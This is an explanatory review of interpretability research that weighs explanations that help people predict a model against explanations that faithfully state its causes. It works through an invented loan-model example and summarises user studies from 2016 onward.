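# Should interpretability research aim at explanations that help people predict what a model will do?

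## The two standards, and how prediction became a test of explanations (2016–2017)

Interpretability researchers try to explain why machine learning models produce the outputs they do. This is difficult because nobody writes down the rules by which an image classifier or a language model works. A training procedure adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, and someone who reads the finished weights learns almost nothing from them. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations. In this literature, an explanation is any account of why a model behaves as it does, such as a few highlighted words in a text that the model classified, a rule, a sentence of plain English, or a description of the model's internal parts.

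Researchers disagree about what makes one explanation better than another. One standard is whether the explanation helps an observer, usually a person, predict what the model will do or use the model. The other is whether it correctly states the causes of the model's behaviour. Some explanations meet both standards and others meet only one, so the choice of standard affects which experiments researchers run and which methods they keep.

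### The terms of the dispute

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. Recent work usually defines it in terms of explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), for example, defines it as the degree to which someone who receives a model's explanations can correctly predict its outputs. Because an observer may predict a model fairly well without an explanation, experimenters measure accuracy with and without one. The difference is the simulatability gain.

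There are two common prediction tasks. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer knows the model's output on one input and predicts its output on a changed version of that input. Hase and Bansal (2020) defined the two tasks this way in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses the same distinction.

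*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper's example is a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each decision. Its text may be very convincing, but nothing in its training requires that text to reflect the process that produced the decision.

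The usual way to check a causal claim is to deliberately change an input, or a value inside the model, and see what happens. This idea, called intervention, is older than machine learning. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, Miller (2017) reports that interventionist theories count one event as a cause of another when someone can change the second solely by intervening on the first.

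### A loan model

An invented case shows how an explanation can meet one standard but not the other. A bank uses a loan model that looks only at postcode, approving everyone in one district and refusing everyone else. Nobody at the bank knows this. Of 100 applicants, 50 live in the district, and 45 of them have high incomes. Of the 50 who live elsewhere, only five do. Approving high earners and refusing low earners would therefore give the same decision as the model for 90 of the 100 applicants. The exceptions are the five low earners inside the district, whom the model approves, and the five high earners outside it, whom it refuses.

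An observer who reads the application forms without any explanation predicts 60 of the model's 100 decisions correctly. The observer then receives one of three explanations. The first is an income rule, that the model approves people with high incomes. The second is a postcode rule, that the model approves people from a particular district. The third is the complete list of the model's weights, which contains many thousands of numbers.

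| What the observer has | Correct predictions out of 100 | Simulatability gain | Correct about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | – | – |
| Income rule | 90 | 30 | No |
| Postcode rule | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| All the weights | 60 | 0 | Yes |

The income rule does well because income and postcode usually go together in this group. Changing an applicant's income but not their postcode shows that the rule is wrong. If a well-paid applicant from the district has the salary on their form cut to a third, the observer with the income rule expects a refusal, but the model still approves the loan. If every high earner were made a low earner and vice versa, the observer with the income rule would be right about only ten of the 100 applicants, while the observer with the postcode rule would still be right about all of them.

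So an explanation can predict decisions well and still be wrong about what causes them. The false explanation may also be more plausible than the true one, since most people expect a lender to look at income and would be surprised to hear that only the postcode counts. The score of 90 depends on the applicants as much as on the rule. In a city where income and postcode agreed for only 60 people in 100, the income rule would help the observer no more than having no explanation.

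The list of weights fails in the opposite way. It is complete and determines every decision, but a person with a pencil could not work out a decision from it in any useful amount of time. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes the same extreme for image classifiers, where an explanation consisting of all the parameters is entirely faithful and contains everything needed to predict the label of any image. How useful the list is depends on the observer. A programmer could load the weights onto a computer and get all 100 decisions right, but only by running the model again, and would still have no general idea of whom it approves.

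### Simulatability as a property of the model

The prediction test took shape between the summer of 2016 and February 2017. Its first version did not involve a separate explanation. In a workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine learning papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the word, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability ranged from trust to fairness to scientific discovery. The common thread he found was that people ask for interpretability when the score a model is trained to maximise differs from what they care about once the model is in use. In his example, an employer wants productive staff but also ethical and lawful hiring decisions, and has no formula for ethics to put into the training objective.

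Lipton split the proposals in the literature into two families. Transparency is about how the model works. Post-hoc explanation covers whatever else people can extract from a model after training, such as a verbal justification, a picture of the parts of an image that most affect the output, or a list of similar past cases. He then divided transparency into three levels. For the training algorithm, the question is whether training is guaranteed to settle on a single solution. For the components, it is whether each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. For the whole model, it is whether a person could hold it in mind at once, which Lipton called simulatability.

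Under Lipton's strict definition, a person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in "reasonable" time. The observer therefore predicts the loan model's output by running the model themselves. The model would be simulatable if it were written as a one-line rule about postcodes, but not if the same behaviour were spread over thousands of weights. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition kept the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. He also noted that, for some models, the answer depends on whether one considers the whole model or a single prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may have far too many branches for anyone to survey, while the path a single case takes is short enough to follow by hand.

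This definition conflicted with a common belief of the time, that simple kinds of model are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which a person can do for ten inputs but not for a hundred thousand. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large enough example of any of them may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

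He saw both value and risk in post-hoc explanations. He pointed out that people are interpretable only in the sense that they give reasons for what they do, and that these reasons can be informative even if the process that produces them is separate from the one that produced the decision. But he warned that someone who optimises explanations to satisfy an audience may end up, intentionally or not, with plausible but misleading ones. He compared these to the explanations of officials who credit admissions decisions to "leadership" when the real ground is race or gender.

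One of Lipton's examples shows the difference between causal claims about a model and causal claims about the world. Caruana and colleagues had described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. It is therefore true that the model lowers its risk estimate when a patient has asthma, but false that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. The dispute over explanations concerns claims about the model, and a faithful explanation of a flawed model will describe its flaws accurately.

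### From a property to a test

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed explaining complex data through typical examples together with "criticism", meaning cases that the typical examples fail to represent. Their stated purpose was to help users build better mental models. Later writers also attribute to Kim and colleagues a definition of interpretability that is itself a prediction test. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey with an application to insurance, reports this definition as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result.

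The same idea entered a large public research programme that August, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a four-year effort on explainable AI. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), targets end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue or a test operator deciding how to use an autonomous system on future missions. Explanations were to give these users reasons for the system's individual decisions, a sense of its strengths and weaknesses, and an understanding of how it would behave in the future.

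The agency called measuring success "a research challenge in its own right" and offered a first list of measures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the programme manager's slides for the meeting with prospective bidders, groups about a dozen of them under headings such as user satisfaction, task performance and trust. The "mental model" heading includes two predictions that the user should be able to make, "what will it do" and "how do I intervene". Prediction was one measure among many, alongside users' ratings of how clear an explanation was. The pairing of these two predictions is still notable, because the income rule in the loan example would help a user predict what the model will do but mislead them about how to change the result.

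### Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal

Six months later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) published *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, the paper that later work cites most often for the test itself. They criticised two common ways of evaluating interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few non-zero weights, and then optimised within that class. Both approaches, they wrote, rested on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". Neither could settle whether a model that relies on few features is easier to understand than one that relies on few typical examples.

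They defined interpretability as the ability to explain, or to present in understandable terms, to a human. They did not think every system needs it. Software that sorts mail by postal code or serves advertisements runs without explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the result. The need arises when the goal is incomplete, meaning that nobody can fully state what the system should do. They distinguished this from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't do the same for a requirement that nobody has managed to write down.

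In several of their cases, an explanation gives a person a chance to notice what the formal objective missed. Engineers cannot test a complex system for every failure because they cannot list every situation in which it might fail. A lender may find its idea of fairness too abstract to encode in a model, or may guard against known biases and overlook one that nobody had considered. A clinical system may optimize for lower cholesterol, which is measurable, and not account for whether patients will keep taking the drug. Similarly, the loan model's accuracy on past loans might look excellent, and only someone who learned that it decides by postcode would think to ask whether the bank may lawfully do that.

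This argument gives people a role that no score can replace, but it also makes it more important to get the causes right. An observer who believes the income rule will look for the wrong fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality among the properties that interpretability can help to check, and note that an explanation may be feasible and still not match a causal structure. They present this mismatch as something for the person to catch. In the loan example, the person would catch it only after trying an input for which income and postcode would lead to different decisions.

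For evaluation they proposed three grades, which differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. It gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive kind of evaluation. If a system is supposed to help doctors with diagnosis, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the experimenters count better diagnoses, errors found, or cases of discrimination avoided. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations from human experts as a baseline.

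Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can stand in for specialists. It suits general questions, such as which forms of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. The prediction test is an evaluation of this type.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a model, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, and optimises it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments on people had shown that the property tracks understanding, but they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

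The last label has since changed meaning. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, uses the same three labels but takes "functionally-grounded" to mean that an explanation accurately reflects the model, which is faithfulness or close to it. In 2017 the term covered any measurable proxy for human understanding, provided that earlier tests on people justified the proxy. The original scheme therefore has no separate grade for whether an explanation gives the correct causes.

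Two of the paper's three example experiments in the human-grounded grade are binary forced choice and forward simulation. In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the one they find better. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and must produce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". If the model would wrongly refuse a sound borrower, the right answer is "refuse", so the test measures knowledge of the model rather than knowledge of lending. As an illustration, the paper cites an older experiment on topic models, programs that sort the words of a text collection into themes. Participants had to find the difference between the model's true output and a corrupted one, which they can do only if they understand what the model would really produce.

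Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation differs from the task now called that. In their version, people get an explanation, an input and the model's output, and say what would need to change for the model to give a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal later asked participants to predict the model's output on an input that had already been edited, because free-form suggestions are hard to collect at scale. Doshi-Velez and Kim had allowed for "related variants", so this change stays within the spirit of their proposal.

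It can still change the result. Suppose an observer who believes the income rule is asked what a refused applicant should do to get a loan. For the 45 low earners outside the district, the observer will say to earn more, which fails every time. For the five high earners, the observer has no answer, because under the income rule they should already have the loan. The observer therefore fails the 2017 task for every refused applicant, even though the same rule gets 90 of the 100 applicants right in forward simulation. On the later task, the result depends on what the editor changes. Changing income alone will show that the rule is wrong, but the rule will keep its high score if income and postcode change together, as when someone is promoted and then moves to a better district.

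### The case for the human standard

The best argument for judging explanations by their effect on people starts from the meaning of "explain". Miller, who drew on more than 250 social science publications, quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's remark that explaining involves three parts: "Someone explains something to someone." Finding the causes of an event is therefore a separate task from communicating the relevant ones to a particular person. People rarely want every cause. They ask why one thing happened rather than another they had expected, and an explainer selects one or two causes that answer that question and leaves out what the listener already knows. By this account, the list of weights is a poor explanation even though every number in it is correct, because it doesn't answer any question a loan applicant or bank manager would ask.

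The second, practical part of the argument is that predictions can be scored. Anyone with access to a model can check its output on a given input, but nobody knows the "true reasons" of a large neural network well enough to check an explanation against them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* concedes that this is a problem for the rival standard, accuracy to the model, which can be very hard to measure well for explanations that show which parts of an input mattered. Prediction scores also make different kinds of explanation comparable. An experimenter can give highlighted words, rules or typical examples to different groups of people and count how many outputs each group predicts correctly. The score also depends less on how much people like an explanation. Someone who greatly prefers the income rule will still lose points for the ten applicants it gets wrong, whereas a forced choice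 between explanations would record only the preference.

There is a philosophical claim behind the practical one, that understanding a model is simply being able to predict it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* comes close to this claim when it counts people as understanding a model's rules if they can use the rules they have inferred to predict its output correctly. Hase and Bansal more cautiously treat successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. Their version is easier to defend because, as the loan example shows, a person can predict well on ordinary inputs, which is evidence of understanding, and still be mistaken about the cause.

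Miller's survey emphasizes the audience but still gives causes a central place. He defines interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and his social account of explanation assumes that the explainer has found real causes to choose from. He also describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues on a song recommender, which separately varied whether an explanation was correct and whether it covered all the underlying causes. Participants formed the most accurate mental models when explanations had both properties, though this took them more effort. When explanations lacked one of the two, completeness helped participants' mental models more than correctness did, but incorrect explanations reduced their trust. This gives some support to the human standard's central claim, since an explanation's usefulness to people did not depend only on its accuracy. However,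 the evidence comes from a single kind of system, and misunderstanding why a song was recommended does a listener little harm.

Some later writers have tried to combine the two standards. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, list descriptive accuracy and relevancy as separate requirements, and judge relevancy relative to a human audience. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relays a stronger suggestion, that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model rather than any program. On that view, both standards test what can be inferred from an explanation, but they differ in who or what must be able to make the inference.

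The loan example shows a second difference, in the inputs each standard must cover. The income rule predicts decisions on next month's applicants fairly well if they come from the same city and the same mix of households. It would mislead a regulator who asks whether a refused applicant would have got the loan on a higher salary, and it would mislead the bank if cheap housing went up in the district and low earners moved in. Doshi-Velez and Kim advise researchers to match the type of evaluation to the claim they make, so a test on ordinary inputs supports a claim about ordinary inputs. A claim about why the model decides as it does also needs tests on cases where the possible causes would lead to different decisions.

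## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict models (from 2018)

By 2018, researchers had a prediction test and many methods for producing explanations, but little evidence that the explanations improved anyone's predictions. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) ran the test on a visual question answering model, a neural network that receives a photograph and a question about it and picks one of 1,000 possible answers. An observer could learn the model's habits. When asked about the colour of a small object, it might answer with the dominant colour of the whole picture, and it often relied only on the first few words of the question.

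The researchers recruited 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person was given one question, such as whether it was raining, about 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some people predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During training, some groups learned after each guess what the model had done. Some groups also received one of three explanations: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves; a map of the words and image regions to which the model gave most weight; or a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions that contribute most to an answer.

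Feedback raised the share of people's guesses that matched the model's exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%. It also improved their predictions of whether the model would be right, by about 13 points from 62.66%. The explanations made no statistically significant difference on either task, whether people had them throughout, only in training or only in the test. When the researchers piloted the tasks on themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

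The gain from feedback shows that people could learn much of the model's behaviour from 50 examples, so the explanations did not fail because the task was impossible. The bar chart may have been no use because its five bars left out most of the information that would have helped. The researchers also trained simple programs to predict the model's failures. A program that had only the model's confidence in its top five answers was right 61.43% of the time, barely better than the 58.29% from always guessing that the model would succeed. A program that had the confidence in all 1,000 answers reached 81%.

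### Seeing the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how well people predict a model when they can see all of it in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weight on each feature, and others saw only the resulting price. On ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same rounded prices, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price before seeing it, which is forward simulation.

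People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices best, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worse than people who saw no weights. A linear model with eight inputs is small enough to pass Lipton's strict test of simulatability, but people did not predict its apartment prices well.

Predicting the model better did not help participants use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its price. Those who saw the two-feature model in full followed it no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. The model also made large mistakes on apartments with odd layouts, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see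 the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than participants who could not. This is surprising, because seeing the weight on bathrooms should have helped them spot the mistake.

The later experiments suggest a reason. When people wrote down their own estimates before they met the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out an apartment's unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost vanished. The researchers' best guess was information overload, meaning that people busy with the numbers did not notice the strange apartment. The result means that a person can be good at predicting a model and no better at noticing when it is wrong, but not that transparency makes people credulous in general.

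### Isolating the effect of the explanation

Hase and Bansal thought that earlier simulation tests could not measure how much of a person's score came from the explanation. Their 2020 experiment combined four controls.

The first deals with leakage. LIME, a popular method, displays an estimated probability for the model's output, so anyone who has a LIME explanation of the test item can read off the answer. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another. In the counterfactual test, they explained the model's output on the original input and asked people to predict its output on an altered version.

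They also needed a baseline, so they had each person study the same examples without explanations and make a round of predictions. They wrote that no earlier evaluation had included this control, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment had a similar one, in the groups that received feedback but no explanation.

Another problem is that people can match a good model's output most of the time by answering the question themselves, because the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was right on only half of them, which made this strategy no better than guessing. They also balanced the counterfactual test, so that altering the input changed the model's output half the time.

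Finally, everyone had to answer every item. Some methods produce narrow rules that apply to few inputs, and if people may skip the other inputs, such a method gets a high score based on a handful of cases.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took the tests in person, and some came back for a second, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The tests involved predicting the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used tabular data (records in rows and columns) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

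In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, its correct label, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output on the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

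Hase and Bansal compared five methods. LIME runs the model on variations of one input, fits a weighted sum of features to the outputs, and lists the features with their weights. Anchor searches for a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method classifies an input by its similarity to stored typical cases and shows the most similar one. Because this method is itself a classifier, people who were given it were predicting a slightly different network from everyone else. The composite method combines the other four.

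The table shows each method's simulatability gain in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The left two columns and the right two group the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
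| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only LIME's gain of 11.25 points on tabular data and the prototype method's gain of 9.53 points in counterfactual simulation are statistically significant. Either could still be due to chance, since about one in 20 comparisons would pass the usual threshold even if no method had any effect. Practice may also account for part of any gain, because no group went through both rounds without explanations.

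The other 18 results are too imprecise to show that the methods are useless. The composite method's effect on text, for example, could be anything from a loss of seven points to a gain of 15. For this reason, Hase and Bansal asked readers to treat the results cautiously. Later researchers have run simulation tests with language models as observers, which makes large samples much easier to get.

One example shows that a sound explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. In the altered version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", two other words changed, and the output flipped to negative. Only seven of 13 responses were right after people had seen the explanations. Anchor's rule was that a sentence containing "bittersweet" is positive, which didn't apply to the altered sentence. LIME listed the three words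 that changed but gave each a tiny weight, which gave people no reason to expect the flip. Hase and Bansal concluded that better methods will have to distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary for it.

The participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped people predict the model. On tabular data, composite explanations had an average rating of 5.10, second only to LIME, but raised accuracy by only a third of a point. Prototype explanations got the lowest ratings on tabular data but had the largest gain in counterfactual simulation. Across individual items, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data, so a weak relationship is still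 possible.

### Editing as an alternative to predicting

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported trouble remembering during the test what they had learned from the examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this problem and give people a better chance of learning. Their 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only slightly better than chance at this task (about 60%), while the models were right almost 90% of the time, so participants had few useful hunches of their own. One model was linear and gave each word a weight, and the other used BERT, a neural language model.

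Participants first guessed the model's output on a review. They then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in that output, without changing the guest's opinion of the hotel, and could watch the confidence change as they typed. In training, some of them also saw highlights on the words an explanation method had marked as important. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews. The average participant saw the model's output on about 225 different texts in 90 minutes, far more than in earlier experiments.

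No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. For the linear model, people who had seen the word weights were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. This is a stronger negative result than the earlier ones, because a linear model's weights are the model itself rather than an approximation of it. However, the scoring may have hidden some learning, because the accuracy figure pools all the guesses, including those from the start of training, before participants had seen more than a few explanations.

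The editing task did reveal differences. LIME and integrated gradients, another method that scores each word, gave people no advantage at editing BERT's test reviews. The most effective explanation came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, which matched BERT's output on 88.2% of a separate set of reviews. Participants who had seen this model's word weights, together with the 20 words that counted most towards each class, reversed BERT's output on test reviews 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for participants without explanations. Seeing the linear model's weights helped less when participants edited reviews for the linear model itself. In the test, they lowered its confidence by three points more than the control group did, a difference that the paper calls significant at the 5% level in its text but only at the 10% level in its table of results.

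Like the income rule in the loan example, the imitation reproduces the outputs of a model that works in another way. But editing a review is an intervention, so when participants removed a word that the imitation associated with fake reviews and BERT's confidence fell, they had evidence that the word affected BERT as well. Editing is also easier than predicting an output, which requires people to weigh everything in the review. They need to know only a few words that matter to shift the model's confidence.

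### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

In most practical settings, people don't need to predict the model's output because they can already see it. A loan officer who sees the model recommend refusal must decide whether to follow that recommendation. Knowing the model's postcode rule would let the officer predict every recommendation, but the decision depends on whether this applicant will repay, and judging that also requires some knowledge of lending. The explanation helps only if it leads the officer to distrust the model in the right cases.

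Prediction is therefore a proxy task here, a measurable substitute for the practical goal. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues tested how well proxy tasks reflect that goal. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the results of proxy-task studies did not predict the results of studies in which people made actual decisions, and that people's subjective ratings did not predict their decisions either.

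Experiments on decisions have often found that people trust explanations too readily. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of image classifiers with 950 people, using two methods that produce heat maps and two that compare parts of the image with typical examples. In one task, people saw a single output with its explanation and judged whether the output was correct. They found 60% of the explanations of wrong outputs convincing. For Grad-CAM heat maps on photographs of birds, people believed 72.4% of correct outputs and 67.2% of incorrect ones.

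A second task made it harder for people to simply agree with the model. They saw four candidate outputs for one image, each with its explanation but no class name, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. So the explanations were almost useless in the cases where a person most needs to overrule the model. People still wanted explanations, and for high-risk uses they would switch to a model without them only if its accuracy was 10.9% higher.

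Kim and colleagues attribute the 60% figure to confirmation bias. But their experiment does not show that the explanations caused the misplaced belief, because no group judged the outputs without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the class names were removed.

Spillner and colleagues did include a group without explanations. They analysed answers from 283 people who judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a choice, saw the model's suggestion, and made a final choice. Three of the four groups also saw how much each fact about the student contributed to the suggestion, shown as highlights in the table, a bar chart or text. Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after the suggestion. The model alone was right on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so participants' final choices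 were about as accurate as if they had always followed its suggestions.

When the model disagreed with them, participants changed their minds 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations persuaded people without experience of AI to switch almost as often when the model was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%). Comparisons between the formats are less reliable because the groups with text and bar charts came from a second round of the study, in which a different model made the suggestions.

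Many participants seem not to have read the explanations. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. The model agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and people generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that confirmed their view as on one that contradicted it. A simulation test wouldn't detect this problem because it gives people a reason to study the explanation, while someone making a decision may only glance at it.

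Some results are more encouraging. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions, but also others in which explanations made people rely on a model whether or not it was right. A survey by Rong and colleagues, cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), found that user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

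### Whether more accurate explanations help more

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Colin and colleagues, tested whether explanation methods that score higher for faithfulness better prepare people to predict an image classifier. If they did, researchers could measure faithfulness by computer and skip the human experiments. People studied heat maps of the classifier's decisions and then predicted its outputs on new images. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, there was no clear link between a method's faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the classifier across several image tasks. On some datasets, the more faithful methods did worse. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between people's confidence in an output and three automatic scores for heat maps, though those scores measured whether the heat map covered the right object, not faithfulness.

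These comparisons are hard to interpret because two methods that differ in faithfulness usually also differ in how cluttered or complex their heat maps look, and either difference could affect people's scores. Photographs complicate the comparisons further because people can often guess a classifier's output from the picture alone.

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the data and the model. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a supposed AI sorted into two classes. A single peak or valley determined each line's class, and it was hidden among random ones of similar size. For one group, a heat map marked exactly the region that mattered. For the others, the researchers shifted the heat map so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that region, but it otherwise looked the same. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

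| Overlap of the heat map with the true cause | Average accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy clearly dropped when overlap fell from 100% to 70%, but a further fall to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. So faithfulness affected people's predictions in this experiment, but once the heat map was badly off, making it worse did little further harm. A developer who slightly raises a method's faithfulness score can't assume that users will notice.

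With a perfect heat map, some people became very accurate and others stayed near chance, which the averages don't show. With 70% overlap or less, nobody got more than 75% right. Of the 51 people who had perfect heat maps, only 14 could describe the pattern correctly afterwards, while 31 described a wrong one. Some of those 31 had predicted well. They may have found it hard to put the pattern into words, or been mistaken about the cause, like the observer with the income rule. People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only in the group with perfect heat maps, and in practice users don't know whether their heat maps are perfect.

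### Why so many experiments found no gain

Weak tests partly explain these results. Hase and Bansal's intervals are wide enough to include a useful effect, and their participants had to rely on memory. Pičulin et al. (2025) argue in *Position* that most user studies of explanations lack a baseline or a placebo (an explanation with no real content) and poorly reflect real users and uses. Results also depend on the task. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of software that makes recommendations to groups, gave participants three tests of understanding and got different results from each. A counterfactual question took people about twice as long as a simple prediction and produced fewer right answers, perhaps because it required several predictions in a row.

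But weak tests can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of test detected large effects in other cases. Feedback raised people's accuracy by 30 points in the experiment on visual questions. Seeing two weights made a price model easier to predict, and moving a heat map to the right place raised people's accuracy from near chance to 69%. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the interval for the effect of the linear model's weights on people's guesses runs from −2.1 to 6.7 points, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

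The explanations themselves are the more likely cause, though being unfaithful was not their only fault. Most of them described a single output, and a list of the words that mattered in one review may not help people predict the model's output on the next. The information that did help people applied to many inputs: feedback on the model's habits, two weights that set every price, or a list of the words that usually affect BERT. This may also be why LIME did well on tabular data, where every record has the same features and people can apply what they learn from one case to others. These results can't be generalized to every kind of explanation, because nearly all of the experiments used heat maps, feature weights or typical examples. Language models' explanations of their own answers have been tested with people separately.

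Prediction may also be a poor goal, but the null results are not evidence of this, because a method can fail to improve people's predictions even if doing so may still be worthwhile. The case against prediction as the only goal comes from experiments in which people did well at predicting a model but badly at another task, or the reverse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants could predict the simple model but did not catch its mistakes. Arora and colleagues' participants learned to change BERT's output without getting better at guessing it. A researcher who wants people to catch errors or know how to change a result therefore has to test them on that task, because their prediction scores are not enough to tell how well they will do it.

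## The argument for judging explanations by faithfulness (2017–2022)

When researchers test an explanation on people, the result depends on both the explanation and the people. A good result may mean that the explanation describes the model accurately, or only that it suits its readers. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) warned that researchers who rely on such tests could produce explanations that suit people better but are less accurate.

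Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, such as a decision tree of at most ten levels. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to be easier to follow or more convincing. Even shortening an explanation so that people can understand it counts as persuasive, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

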